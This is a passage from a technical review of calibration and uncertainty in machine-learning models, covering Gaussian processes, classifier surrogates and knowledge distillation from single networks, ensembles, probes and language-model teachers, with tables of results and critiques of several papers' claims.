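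It also may not solve the problem in the ReLU theorem. With an RBF kernel, the variance each process adds cannot exceed the kernel variance, while the logits can keep growing. At a logit of 20 and a logit variance of 1, the confidence is still practically 100%. The textbook Gaussian process avoids this because its mean returns to zero, but then it no longer preserves the network's predictions.

### Six classifiers on data with known probabilities

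In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods on artificial data, which let them check each estimate against the true class probability. Four were neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble whose members are biased towards different classes, a network with dropout at prediction time, and an evidential network, which outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models inputs and classes jointly as a sum of simple distributions and infers their number from the data. All six learned from labels, so none is a surrogate for another.

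Grefsrud and colleagues used two datasets of points in a plane, with 250 to 10,000 training points. In both, the two classes were equally common but differed in their typical distance from the centre. Nearly all the data lay within a radius of 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. The out-of-distribution points lay at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful. Far from the data, the ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability of about 1, with almost no uncertainty about that number, while the Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture also gave about 0.5 there after training on little data, but its probability moved towards 1 as the amount of training data grew.

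Grefsrud and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in the mixture. The cancellation that affects probabilistic circuits could also explain the drift. Far from the data, the widest component dominates the sum, and the prediction becomes that component's class proportions. More data would make those proportions more definite without adding information about the far region.

In the tails of the data, the models rank differently on ordinary calibration. The Gaussian process and the mixture gave probabilities too close to 0.5 there, and their calibration scores got worse. On one dataset, the networks followed the true probabilities in the tail almost perfectly. Under the stated distributions, one class outnumbers the other by billions to one at a radius of 100. If points that far out came from those distributions, near-certainty would be correct and the Gaussian process would be underconfident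 by about 50 percentage points. If they came from somewhere else, 0.5 would be more sensible, but we can't tell from the inputs alone which case applies.

The comparison also shows that the targets affect the width through the kernel. As the training set of one dataset grew from 250 to 10,000 points, the fitted output variance fell from 1.97 to 1.09, and the uncertainty at distant points fell with it. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes identical distributions, the fitted variance shrank almost to zero, and the Gaussian process reported almost no uncertainty, even far from the training data. It still correctly gave a probability of about 0.5, but an engineer could not have used the width to detect novel inputs.

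Replacing the networks' ReLU units with tanh units, which level off, only sometimes raised their uncertainty far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their three datasets, and results on two-dimensional points may not hold for photographs. D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between an RBF kernel's variance and the density of the data to weaken badly in high dimensions.

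### Classifier surrogates in particle physics

Physicists at particle colliders use neural networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Outsiders often can't run these networks because the inputs include detector data that the experiments don't share. In *Classifier Surrogates*, Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2024) built a small public substitute for one network that identifies jets produced by top quarks. The surrogate takes five summary measurements, such as a jet's energy and number of particles, along with the jet's true type. The original network can give different scores to jets with identical summaries, so the surrogate outputs a distribution of possible scores.

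The surrogate's calibration concerns the classifier's score, not the jet's true type. For each of 10,000 jets, the test compared the classifier's actual score with 1,000 scores drawn from the surrogate. The share of actual scores that fell within a given range of the drawn scores very closely matched the stated level for that range. The surrogate couldn't express uncertainty about the true type, because it receives that type as an input.

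To detect unfamiliar inputs, Bieringer and colleagues gave the surrogate a distribution over its weights and measured how much its output varied among 11 sets of weights. They tried both Monte Carlo sampling and variational inference, which fits a simple Gaussian to the weights, to obtain these sets. They then added increasingly large amounts to the momentum, energy or number of particles in 1,000 test jets. The spread in the output grew for all three with Monte Carlo sampling, but only for the number of particles with variational inference.

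Both versions had passed the coverage test on ordinary jets, so that test did not reveal the difference. The wider spread isn't evidence of calibration, because no real jet corresponds to the altered measurements, so the source network has no score to compare with the surrogate's.

### Is the prior doing the work?

The same issue was central to a debate about Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove safety properties of AI systems relative to an explicit model of the world. One participant defended Bayesian methods by arguing that neural networks do not reliably quantify their uncertainty on OOD inputs. Several patterns may fit the training data, and a network often learns only one of them. For example, a network meant to recognise types of tank may instead learn to distinguish night from day. A Bayesian learner would assign some probability to every plausible pattern.

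A critic replied that a Bayesian model is not guaranteed to be reliable on OOD inputs either, because its reliability depends on its prior. With a neural network's implied prior, many of the explanations that still fit the data would contain the same false pattern, and the result would resemble an ensemble of networks. The critic also asked why someone with a better prior would not train an ordinary network to match it. The defender agreed that the result would resemble a large ensemble, but thought an explicitly Bayesian method might still need less compute or be easier to interpret or prove things about.

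The evidence supports a weaker form of the claim about networks. Grefsrud and colleagues' ReLU networks were almost certain far from the training data, but many image classifiers drift towards the class prior on unusual inputs. Networks are therefore unreliable in that an engineer can't predict which will happen without testing.

The critic's point about priors has stronger support. Changing a Gaussian process's kernel reduces its uncertainty from 0.9999 to 0.01 on the same data. D'Angelo and Henning also gave one network two priors over its weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed vastly. The 20 members of Grefsrud and colleagues' ensembles usually agreed with one another far from the data, as the critic would expect.

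The suggestion to train an ordinary network instead is less convincing for inputs far from the data. Under the theorem's mild condition, a single ReLU network's confidence approaches certainty there regardless of how it is regularised, while the confidence of Kristiadi and colleagues' average over many two-class networks stays below a limit. The theorem doesn't rule out an ordinary network for house-number images, so whether the Bayesian version does better on them remains open. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose their prior, and D'Angelo and Henning liken building a desired prior into a network's weights to training on OOD data, because someone must first choose the inputs where the prior should apply. An engineer could train the source network on the same noise images and test whether the Bayesian version still has an advantage.

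## Distilling one network into a smaller network

Engineers usually distil a network into a smaller one to save memory or time, though they might also hope for better calibration. The student normally has no built-in measure of distance from the training data, so any gain in calibration has to come from what it learns, or fails to learn, from the teacher's probabilities.

Most of the experiments measured calibration on ordinary test data, and two measured it on labelled data with distribution shift. Only one used unlabelled OOD inputs, and it tested whether they could be detected as OOD.

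### What the student copies

At a temperature of 1, the label term and the distillation term of the loss combine into one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \bigl[\alpha\, y_j + (1-\alpha)\, p_j\bigr] \log q_j$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $j$, and the label $y_j$ and label weight $\alpha$ are as before. For any one input, the loss is lowest when $q_j$ equals the bracket. Without labels ($\alpha = 0$), the best possible student is therefore an exact copy of the teacher, including its overconfidence.

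Suppose a teacher network gives "cat" a probability of 95% for each photograph in a group, but only 70% of the photographs show cats. A student that matches the teacher exactly is also overconfident by 25 percentage points. If the training target instead combines the true labels, weighted 0.1, with the teacher's probabilities, weighted 0.9, the average target falls to 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.925, and a student that matches it is still overconfident by 22.5 points.

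The labels help in this example because the photographs are new to the teacher. Engineers often distil on the teacher's own training data, where the teacher may be right almost every time because it has already learned the labels. In that case its 95% confidence is lower than its accuracy, and the labels push the student towards 100%. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, describe this by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of a calibrated distribution, with weight $1-k$, and the correct label, with weight $k$. The label's total weight in the student's target is then $\alpha + (1-\alpha)k$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the label makes up 55% of the supposedly soft target.

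Raising the distillation temperature does not, in principle, make the student less confident than the teacher. The usual loss applies the same temperature to both networks, so it is lowest when their logits match (up to a constant), and a student that matches the teacher this way is just as confident when run at a temperature of 1. In practice, students fit the teacher imperfectly, and the temperature affects which errors they make.

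If the engineer instead softens only the teacher, dividing its logits by 1.5 before distillation begins, a perfect student learns the smaller logits and keeps them. For the house number labelled "cat" with 97% confidence, this reduces the gap between logits from 5.7 to 3.8 and the confidence to 83%. This is temperature scaling applied to the teacher, and the engineer could also apply it directly to the student.

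### Students of calibrated teachers

If a student copies its teacher's probabilities, a calibrated teacher should produce a calibrated student. Busbridge and colleagues tested this with language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They trained students of 198 million parameters using only the probabilities from teachers of several sizes, at a temperature of 1. The teachers' ECE was between 0.4% and 0.6%. The students and teachers were trained on different parts of the data.

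These students were also well calibrated on held-out text from the same source, which is an in-distribution test. Students that had learned only the teacher's most probable token each time were overconfident. The ambiguous pictures that a teacher rates 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" illustrate why. A student given only the top answer sees "cat" every time and learns to give it 100%, although 40% of the pictures show dogs.

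More training widened the difference. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to more than 100 billion, ECE fell for students that learned full distributions and rose for students that learned top answers. The second group was getting better at predicting the teacher's top answer, and its confidence was well calibrated for that task. Measuring calibration only against the teacher's top answer would therefore have favored the students that were overconfident about the actual text.

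The students trained on full distributions didn't copy their teachers perfectly either. Busbridge and colleagues grouped predictions by the student's confidence and compared that confidence with the teacher's average in each group. The two matched when the student was confident, but at lower confidence levels the student tended to be less confident than the teacher, and this gap grew with the teacher's size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student also grew as the teachers improved, and beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student.

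Imperfect copying can occasionally help. Some students larger than their teachers reached a lower log loss on the text than the teachers did, but with enough distillation data, their loss rose again until it matched the teachers'. An advantage that depends on incomplete training can disappear with longer training.

With teachers this well calibrated, the experiment could show that distillation preserves calibration, but hardly that it improves it.

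### Softening an overconfident teacher

Image classifiers give a harder test because they often start out overconfident. Kim, Park and colleagues distilled two networks trained on CIFAR-100, first as they were and then with the teacher's logits divided by 1.5. In both cases they used a distillation temperature of 4 and a label weight of 0.1. They reported the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately. The difference between the parts is average confidence minus accuracy, which gives the confidence figures below. All figures are percentages on in-distribution test images:

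| Teacher and student | Teacher's outputs | Teacher: accuracy | Teacher: confidence | Teacher: ECE | Student: accuracy | Student: confidence | Student: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 79.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 | 72.7 | 89.6 | 16.9 |
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | Softened | 79.4 | 78.8 | 2.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 8.7 |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 75.6 | 86.8 | 11.2 | 75.3 | 86.5 | 11.1 |
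| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | Softened | 75.6 | 77.5 | 3.0 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 3.6 |

The ShuffleNetV1 student had about the same average confidence as its teacher, but its accuracy was nearly 7 points lower, so its calibration was much worse. The WRN-16-2 student matched its teacher in confidence and accuracy, and therefore in ECE. Compression can worsen calibration even when average confidence barely changes, because the smaller network makes more mistakes.

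Softening the teacher substantially reduced the student's ECE in both pairs, but ShuffleNetV1 still wasn't well calibrated, because a temperature that suits the teacher's accuracy is too low for a less accurate student. An engineer who wants calibrated confidence from the student should measure the student's accuracy on held-out data instead of relying on the teacher's calibration.

Kim, Park and colleagues instead emphasise that, across 17 teachers, the teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did ($R^2$ of 0.92 and 0.90 for two students, against 0.68 and 0.56). That is a reason to calibrate a teacher before distillation, but it isn't evidence about the student's calibration. They don't report the ECE of the same small networks trained on labels alone, or of the ordinary students after temperature scaling, so we can't tell from the table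 whether distillation was the best way to get these results.

### Distilling on blended images

Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, changed the transfer set instead. They used mixup, which blends two training images in random proportions, and trained the student to match the teacher's output for each blend. The teacher itself had never trained on blends. The student was a small version of MobileNetV2 with about 2.6 million parameters, and the four teachers were much larger networks that had first trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the students learned without any labels, at a temperature of 2. The table gives in-distribution results. A positive gap means that average confidence was higher than accuracy, in percentage points:

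| Teacher | Teacher: gap | Teacher: ECE | Ordinary student: gap | Ordinary student: ECE | Mixup student: gap | Mixup student: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | 0.005 | +3.5 | 0.040 | +1.2 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | 0.017 | +4.7 | 0.048 | +3.0 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | 0.062 | +6.0 | 0.061 | +4.8 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | 0.029 | −3.1 | 0.031 | −3.6 | 0.036 |

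Ordinary distillation never noticeably improved calibration over the teacher. The two most accurate teachers were right about 92% of the time, but their students were right only 83% of the time and were moderately overconfident. The other two students were closer to their teachers in accuracy and reproduced their calibration errors almost exactly, whether overconfident or underconfident.

Mixup reduced the students' ECE for three teachers and increased it for the underconfident one. It also raised all four students' accuracy, which explains part of the improvement. For example, the ConvNeXt-Large student became 3.5 points more accurate and only 1.2 points more confident.

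Raising the distillation temperature made these imperfect students less confident, but whether this improved their calibration depended on the teacher. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the ECE of the mixup student taught by ResNet152V2 fell from 0.050 to 0.037. The ECE of the student taught by ConvNeXt-Tiny rose from 0.036 to 0.067 because that student was already underconfident.

Distillation looks better when the student is compared with the same small network trained on labels. Medina and colleagues report a baseline MobileNetV2 with 81.1% accuracy, 95.3% average confidence and an ECE of 0.142, far worse than that of any distilled student. A small network may therefore be better calibrated when trained on a good teacher's outputs than when trained on labels, even if it is no better calibrated than the teacher.

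However, some of the baseline figures are unreliable. The reported ECE for the CIFAR-10 baseline is 0.107, but a model with 96.35% accuracy and 98.63% average confidence cannot have an ECE above about 0.05. The claim that distillation with mixup cuts overconfidence tenfold on that dataset therefore has no sound basis.

Medina and colleagues then tested the students on CIFAR-100-C, which adds fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to the test images. The corrupted images keep their labels, so they could have computed ECE, but they report only accuracy. In the heaviest fog, the mixup student of ConvNeXt-Large classified 64.9% of images correctly, compared with 46.9% for the baseline. At the strongest level of pixelation, it was slightly less accurate than the baseline (18.1% against 19.5%). Higher accuracy in fog would reduce overconfidence if confidence stayed the same, but the student's confidence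 may have risen as well.

A student may not behave like its teacher on inputs that differ from the original data. For the ConvNeXt-Large pair, Medina and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student of 0.039 on ordinary images and 0.320 on blends, even though the student had trained on blends. They also report that ShiftKD, a 2025 benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods under two kinds of distribution shift, found substantial degradation across the board. This is another reason to test a distilled student directly on shifted data, though degraded performance does not by itself show that calibration is worse.

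### Teaching the teacher to be unsure

Dividing every logit by 1.5 lowers confidence on easy and hard inputs alike. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, a separate group, propose Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation (CUD), which targets the hard ones. It has two parts:

1. Fine-tune the teacher with a loss that gives extra weight to hard examples and rewards spread-out probabilities where the teacher is wrong or unsure.
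2. During distillation, whenever the teacher's top class is wrong, move some of its probability to the correct class.

The amount moved in the second step is

$$\delta = \min\bigl\{\eta\, p_{\text{wrong}},\; m\,(p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}})\bigr\}$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ and $m = 0.7$. If the teacher gives a wrong class 80% and the correct class 10%, the two limits are 0.40 and 0.49. The method moves 0.40, leaving 40% on the wrong class and 50% on the correct one. All other classes keep their probabilities.

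The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, a language model that here classified short texts, and the students were smaller BERT models. CUD made the smallest student considerably more accurate than ordinary distillation did, raising its accuracy from 80.6% to 91.2% on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank with 77 classes. But in-distribution calibration got worse. Compared with AD-KD, another distillation method, the results were:

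| Dataset | ECE: AD-KD | ECE: CUD | Brier score: AD-KD | Brier score: CUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.039 | 0.359 | 0.112 | 0.237 |
| CLINC150 | 0.021 | 0.394 | 0.068 | 0.228 |
| TREC | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| MASSIVE | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.176 |
| AG News | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.095 |

The CUD students were underconfident. On Banking77 they were right more than 91% of the time, so with an ECE of 0.359, their average confidence was probably below 60%. Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence. That may be true of a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, but such a system would also send many cases that the student had classified correctly. Brier scores were also worse on four of the five datasets, so the problem isn't limited to ECE.

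On Banking77, CUD had an ECE of 0.277 and AD-KD had 0.791 when ECE was computed only on wrong predictions. Accuracy on wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this ECE equals the model's average confidence on its mistakes. A model can lower it by being less confident about everything, so a lower score isn't evidence of better calibration.

In the test on unlabelled OOD inputs, students trained on Banking77 had to distinguish Banking77 texts from those in the other datasets. CUD did this slightly better than AD-KD, with an AUROC of 0.945 against 0.939 for CLINC150 and 0.968 against 0.958 for MASSIVE. At a threshold that accepted 95% of Banking77 texts, CUD wrongly accepted 24% of CLINC150 texts, compared with 30% for AD-KD. This is a useful improvement in detection, but the test did not measure calibration on the OOD texts.

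### When the teacher has seen the answer

In some newer training methods for language models, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and the teacher's advantage is extra information. In on-policy distillation, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study it, the steps are roughly these:

1. The student answers a question and states its confidence in words, such as "Confidence: 0.85".
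2. The teacher, which is the same model, reads the question along with extra evidence, such as an expert's solution or feedback on an attempt.
3. At every token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including at the tokens that state the confidence.

The teacher's confidence near 1 is justified because the teacher is given the solution, but the student learns to output the same confidence without being given it.

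Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's true chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has evidence $z$. The student can't see $z$, so it minimizes squared error against the teacher's chance by predicting the average of $\mu_T(x,z)$ over the evidence used in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average exceeds $\mu(x)$ when the evidence has been selected to be helpful.

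How the teacher's hints are selected affects the student's calibration more than the student's lack of access to them. Suppose the student answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If half the possible hints give the teacher a 70% chance of success and the other half give it a 10% chance, the average is 40%, and a student that learns this average is calibrated. But if every hint is a correct solution and the teacher succeeds 95% of the time, the student learns 95% and is overconfident by 55 points.

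Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods, SDFT and SDPO, on two models. These are the in-distribution results, with average confidence and accuracy in percent and ECE in brackets:

| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7 / 31.0 (0.587) | 97.2 / 49.1 (0.486) | 93.5 / 80.6 (0.157) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 (0.324) | 99.6 / 67.6 (0.321) | 97.3 / 66.2 (0.298) |
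| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1 / 33.8 (0.492) | 88.2 / 45.2 (0.429) | 94.9 / 63.0 (0.286) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 (0.367) | 98.1 / 67.6 (0.304) | 98.5 / 68.0 (0.314) |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them shrank and ECE fell. Zhang and colleagues say that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their own results show the opposite. The models were severely overconfident before distillation and mostly remained so afterward.

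Stated confidence became less informative in some cases. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one in 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. Most of the other pairs were probably ties, since the average confidence was 99.6%.

The proposed remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence target with the student's own success rate over several attempts at each question (eight is usually enough). If the student succeeds three times out of eight, it is trained to output a confidence of 0.375. On Qwen3-8B, CaOPD had a lower ECE than SDFT on both science questions (0.266 versus 0.486) and tool use (0.228 versus 0.321). The CaOPD student was underconfident on the science questions, with an average confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%.

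Zhang and colleagues also tested explicit distribution shift by training Qwen3-8B on tool use and testing it on chemistry questions. ECE was 0.599 with SDFT and 0.358 with CaOPD. CaOPD's calibration improvement partly carried over to the new domain, but an average error of 36 percentage points is still too large for the stated confidence to be reliable.

### Learning from a probe on hidden states

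A network's internal activations may contain better information about its chance of being right than its output does. A probe is a small model that predicts something from these activations. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, trained one to predict correct answers from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained a student of 86 million parameters to match the probe instead of the language model's own output. On algebra problems with five possible answers, an in-distribution test, the results were:

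| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Ordinary student | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

The ordinary student was somewhat less overconfident than its teacher but also much less accurate. The student taught by the probe was far better calibrated. Brown and Russell attribute this to information about uncertainty in the teacher's activations that its output distorts.

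The true labels could also explain much of the improvement in calibration. The probe was trained on 20 passes through labelled examples, whereas the teacher had only five worked examples in its prompt. A small network trained directly on the labels reached 29.3% accuracy, about the same as the probe-taught student. Fine-tuning the teacher on the labels raised its accuracy to 52.3% and its student's to 27.8%. Brown and Russell don't report confidence for either experiment, which would show whether the activations or the labels improved the calibration. Errors in confidence can also cancel out in an average, so an ECE for each model would be more convincing.

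### Does the probe's calibration carry over?

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested probes outside their training domain. They worked with models that reason in text before answering, and fitted a linear probe to the activations just before the final answer. The probe learned to predict whether the answer would be correct, using questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of the stated confidence and of the probe was:

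| Question set | Type of test | Accuracy | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | In-distribution | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | Labelled shift | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | Labelled shift | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Labelled shift | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The results under shift are impressive because the model's accuracy differs so much between the two datasets. A forecaster that always stated 72.9%, the average accuracy on TriviaQA, would have an ECE of 0.663 on SimpleQA-Verified. The probe must therefore have responded to something in the activations that distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

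To turn the probe into a surrogate that needs no access to activations, Xi and colleagues had the model answer each training question 20 times, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a base model from the same family on the edited answers. A second language model removed answers whose wording no longer matched the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.

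The resulting student had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the original model. Averaged over the other three sets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The improvement therefore holds outside the training domain, although the student's error there is about twice the probe's average of 0.056. A variant that used the average probe score for each question, instead of a separate score for each answer, reduced the student's average ECE on those three sets to 0.099. A student trained on the unedited answers was almost as miscalibrated as the original model, so most of the gain came from the new confidence scores.

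Xi and colleagues also tried using the model's success rate over repeated attempts as the target, as CaOPD does. The success rate estimated accuracy better than the probe did but produced a less calibrated student. They suggest that a success rate varies partly for reasons that the model's activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation. The probe's scores depend entirely on the activations, so a student from the same family has a better chance of learning the rule behind them. If this explanation is right, the most accurate targets aren't always the best for teaching calibration.

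All four question sets consist of factual questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. It was also poor at choosing among several answers to the same question. When one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question were picked at random, it scored the correct one higher only about 65% of the time. The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer correctly, so an engineer could use it to decide when to consult a person but would gain little by using it to pick the best of 20 attempts.

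None of these students gives a confidence for each step of a long task, which an agent that plans, calls tools and reacts to the results would need. In their tool-use tests, Zhang and colleagues attach one confidence to a whole response, and they leave confidence at each step to future work. Small errors in confidence at each step could compound into a large error over the whole task. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of 20 independent steps, that implies a 67% chance that all of them succeed. If the true chance is 95% per step, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time.

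## Distilling an ensemble or Bayesian model into one network

A student that copies one overconfident network tends to be overconfident too. An ensemble is a more promising teacher because its average prediction is often less confident. Suppose three networks, trained from different random starting points, each give the house number a 97% probability of being a different animal. The highest average probability is then about 33%. If all three give "cat" 97%, the average is also 97%, so averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree.

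Running a hundred networks takes a hundred times as much computation as running one, which is the usual reason for distilling them into a single student. Comparing the student with an ordinary single network shows whether distillation improved on ordinary training, and comparing it with the teacher shows how much was lost. Both comparisons are needed because a student can outperform the single network and still lose most of the ensemble's advantage.

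### The average and the spread

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose one member of a two-network ensemble gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. For another picture, both give it 0.5. The average is 0.5 each time, but in the first case the networks disagree, as they might about something unfamiliar, and in the second they agree that the picture is ambiguous. Entropy separates the two cases:

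$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H[p^{(m)}]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}$$

where $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of member $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ members, and $I$, the mutual information, is whatever remains.

| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
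| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed training the student to copy the spread as well. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has a positive number $\alpha_c$, called a concentration, for each class. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the concentrations, and a larger sum means a narrower spread. For each input, the loss is

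$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) + \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_c (\alpha_c - 1)\ln p^{(m)}_c$$

with $\Gamma$ the gamma function. It is low when the Dirichlet puts high density on the members' actual predictions. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, the best concentrations are about 0.65 each, and the density piles up near 0 and 1. For two members at 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the concentrations grow, so the distribution narrows to a point.

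In both cases the student's probability for "cat" is still 50%. An engineer can use the spread to flag the first picture for human review, but copying the spread doesn't by itself make the 50% better calibrated. Copying it can even distort the average, because the loss depends on the logarithms of the members' probabilities. If nine members out of ten give "cat" 50% and the tenth gives it one in a million, the ensemble's average is 45%, but the best-fitting Dirichlet has an average of about 34%.

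### How much survives on ordinary images

Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They distilled each ensemble in both ways and compared the students with the ensemble and with its individual members, so the experiment supports both comparisons. These are the in-distribution results, with ECE in percent:

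| Training set | Measure | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| TinyImageNet | ECE | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Log loss | 2.15 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.83 |

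Copying the spread gave a lower ECE but a higher log loss than copying the average on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the student trained on the spread recovered more than half of the ensemble's advantage over a single network in ECE, but only 7% of its advantage in log loss. Its confidence therefore matched its accuracy better overall than a single network's did, but its probabilities for individual images were hardly more informative. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the members' predictions don't follow a Dirichlet distribution, particularly where the members disagree, and that the fitted Dirichlet is too wide.

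The Dirichlet is also hard to train. Malinin and colleagues found that they had to start training at a high temperature, which moves the members' predictions away from 0 and 1, and then gradually lower the temperature. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) reports that training with a Dirichlet failed to converge. *Hydra* (2020) preserves the members' diversity by giving the student a separate output for each member. In *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020), the student learns a distribution over the parameters of the ensemble's predictions.

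### Cheaper teachers

An engineer can get something like an ensemble from one trained network by averaging its predictions over many passes with dropout, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018), in *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, averaged 100 such passes and trained a student of the same size to match the averaged logits, with the true labels as a second target. The results on CIFAR-10's own test images allow both comparisons:

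| | Single network | Teacher (100 passes) | Student (one pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Squared calibration error, in the paper's units | 0.968 | 0.033 | 0.093 |

The student's squared calibration error was about one-tenth of the single network's but nearly three times the teacher's, and the student was slightly underconfident. The single network does best on what the paper calls "negative log-likelihood", but the paper's formula uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the true class. The result falls whenever a model becomes more confident, whether or not its prediction is correct, so it isn't the proper scoring rule of the same name.

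The student is more accurate than the teacher, which suggests that it did more than copy the teacher. Part of the gain in calibration may therefore come from the second round of training with labels rather than from the dropout passes.

#### Evidential networks and bootstraps

Evidential learning trains a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution without any ensemble to copy, usually from the labels alone. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that for a common family of losses the best possible output is

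$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $c$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a certain kind of blurry picture shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. The ideal concentrations are 71 and 31, whether the network learned from a thousand photographs or a million. The spread therefore reflects the setting of $\lambda$ and not how much the network has had the chance to learn. In experiments with growing training sets, accuracy rose but the networks' knowledge uncertainty stayed almost constant.

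Shen and colleagues conclude that a meaningful spread has to come from several models, and they recommend distilling that spread into one network. They train each teacher on a different random subset of the training data, a variant of the bootstrap, and then fit a Dirichlet student as Malinin and colleagues do. This student's knowledge uncertainty did shrink as the training data grew.

Their OOD tests measure detection. With knowledge uncertainty as the score, the bootstrap student trained on CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of 0.95 over four OOD sets, and a student of an ordinary ensemble had 0.93. Belief Matching, an evidential method that learns only from labels, reached 0.94, so distillation gained little on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. The method from *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) reached only 0.88 on CIFAR-10, although it had outperformed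 standard networks and Monte Carlo dropout in that paper's CIFAR-100 tests.

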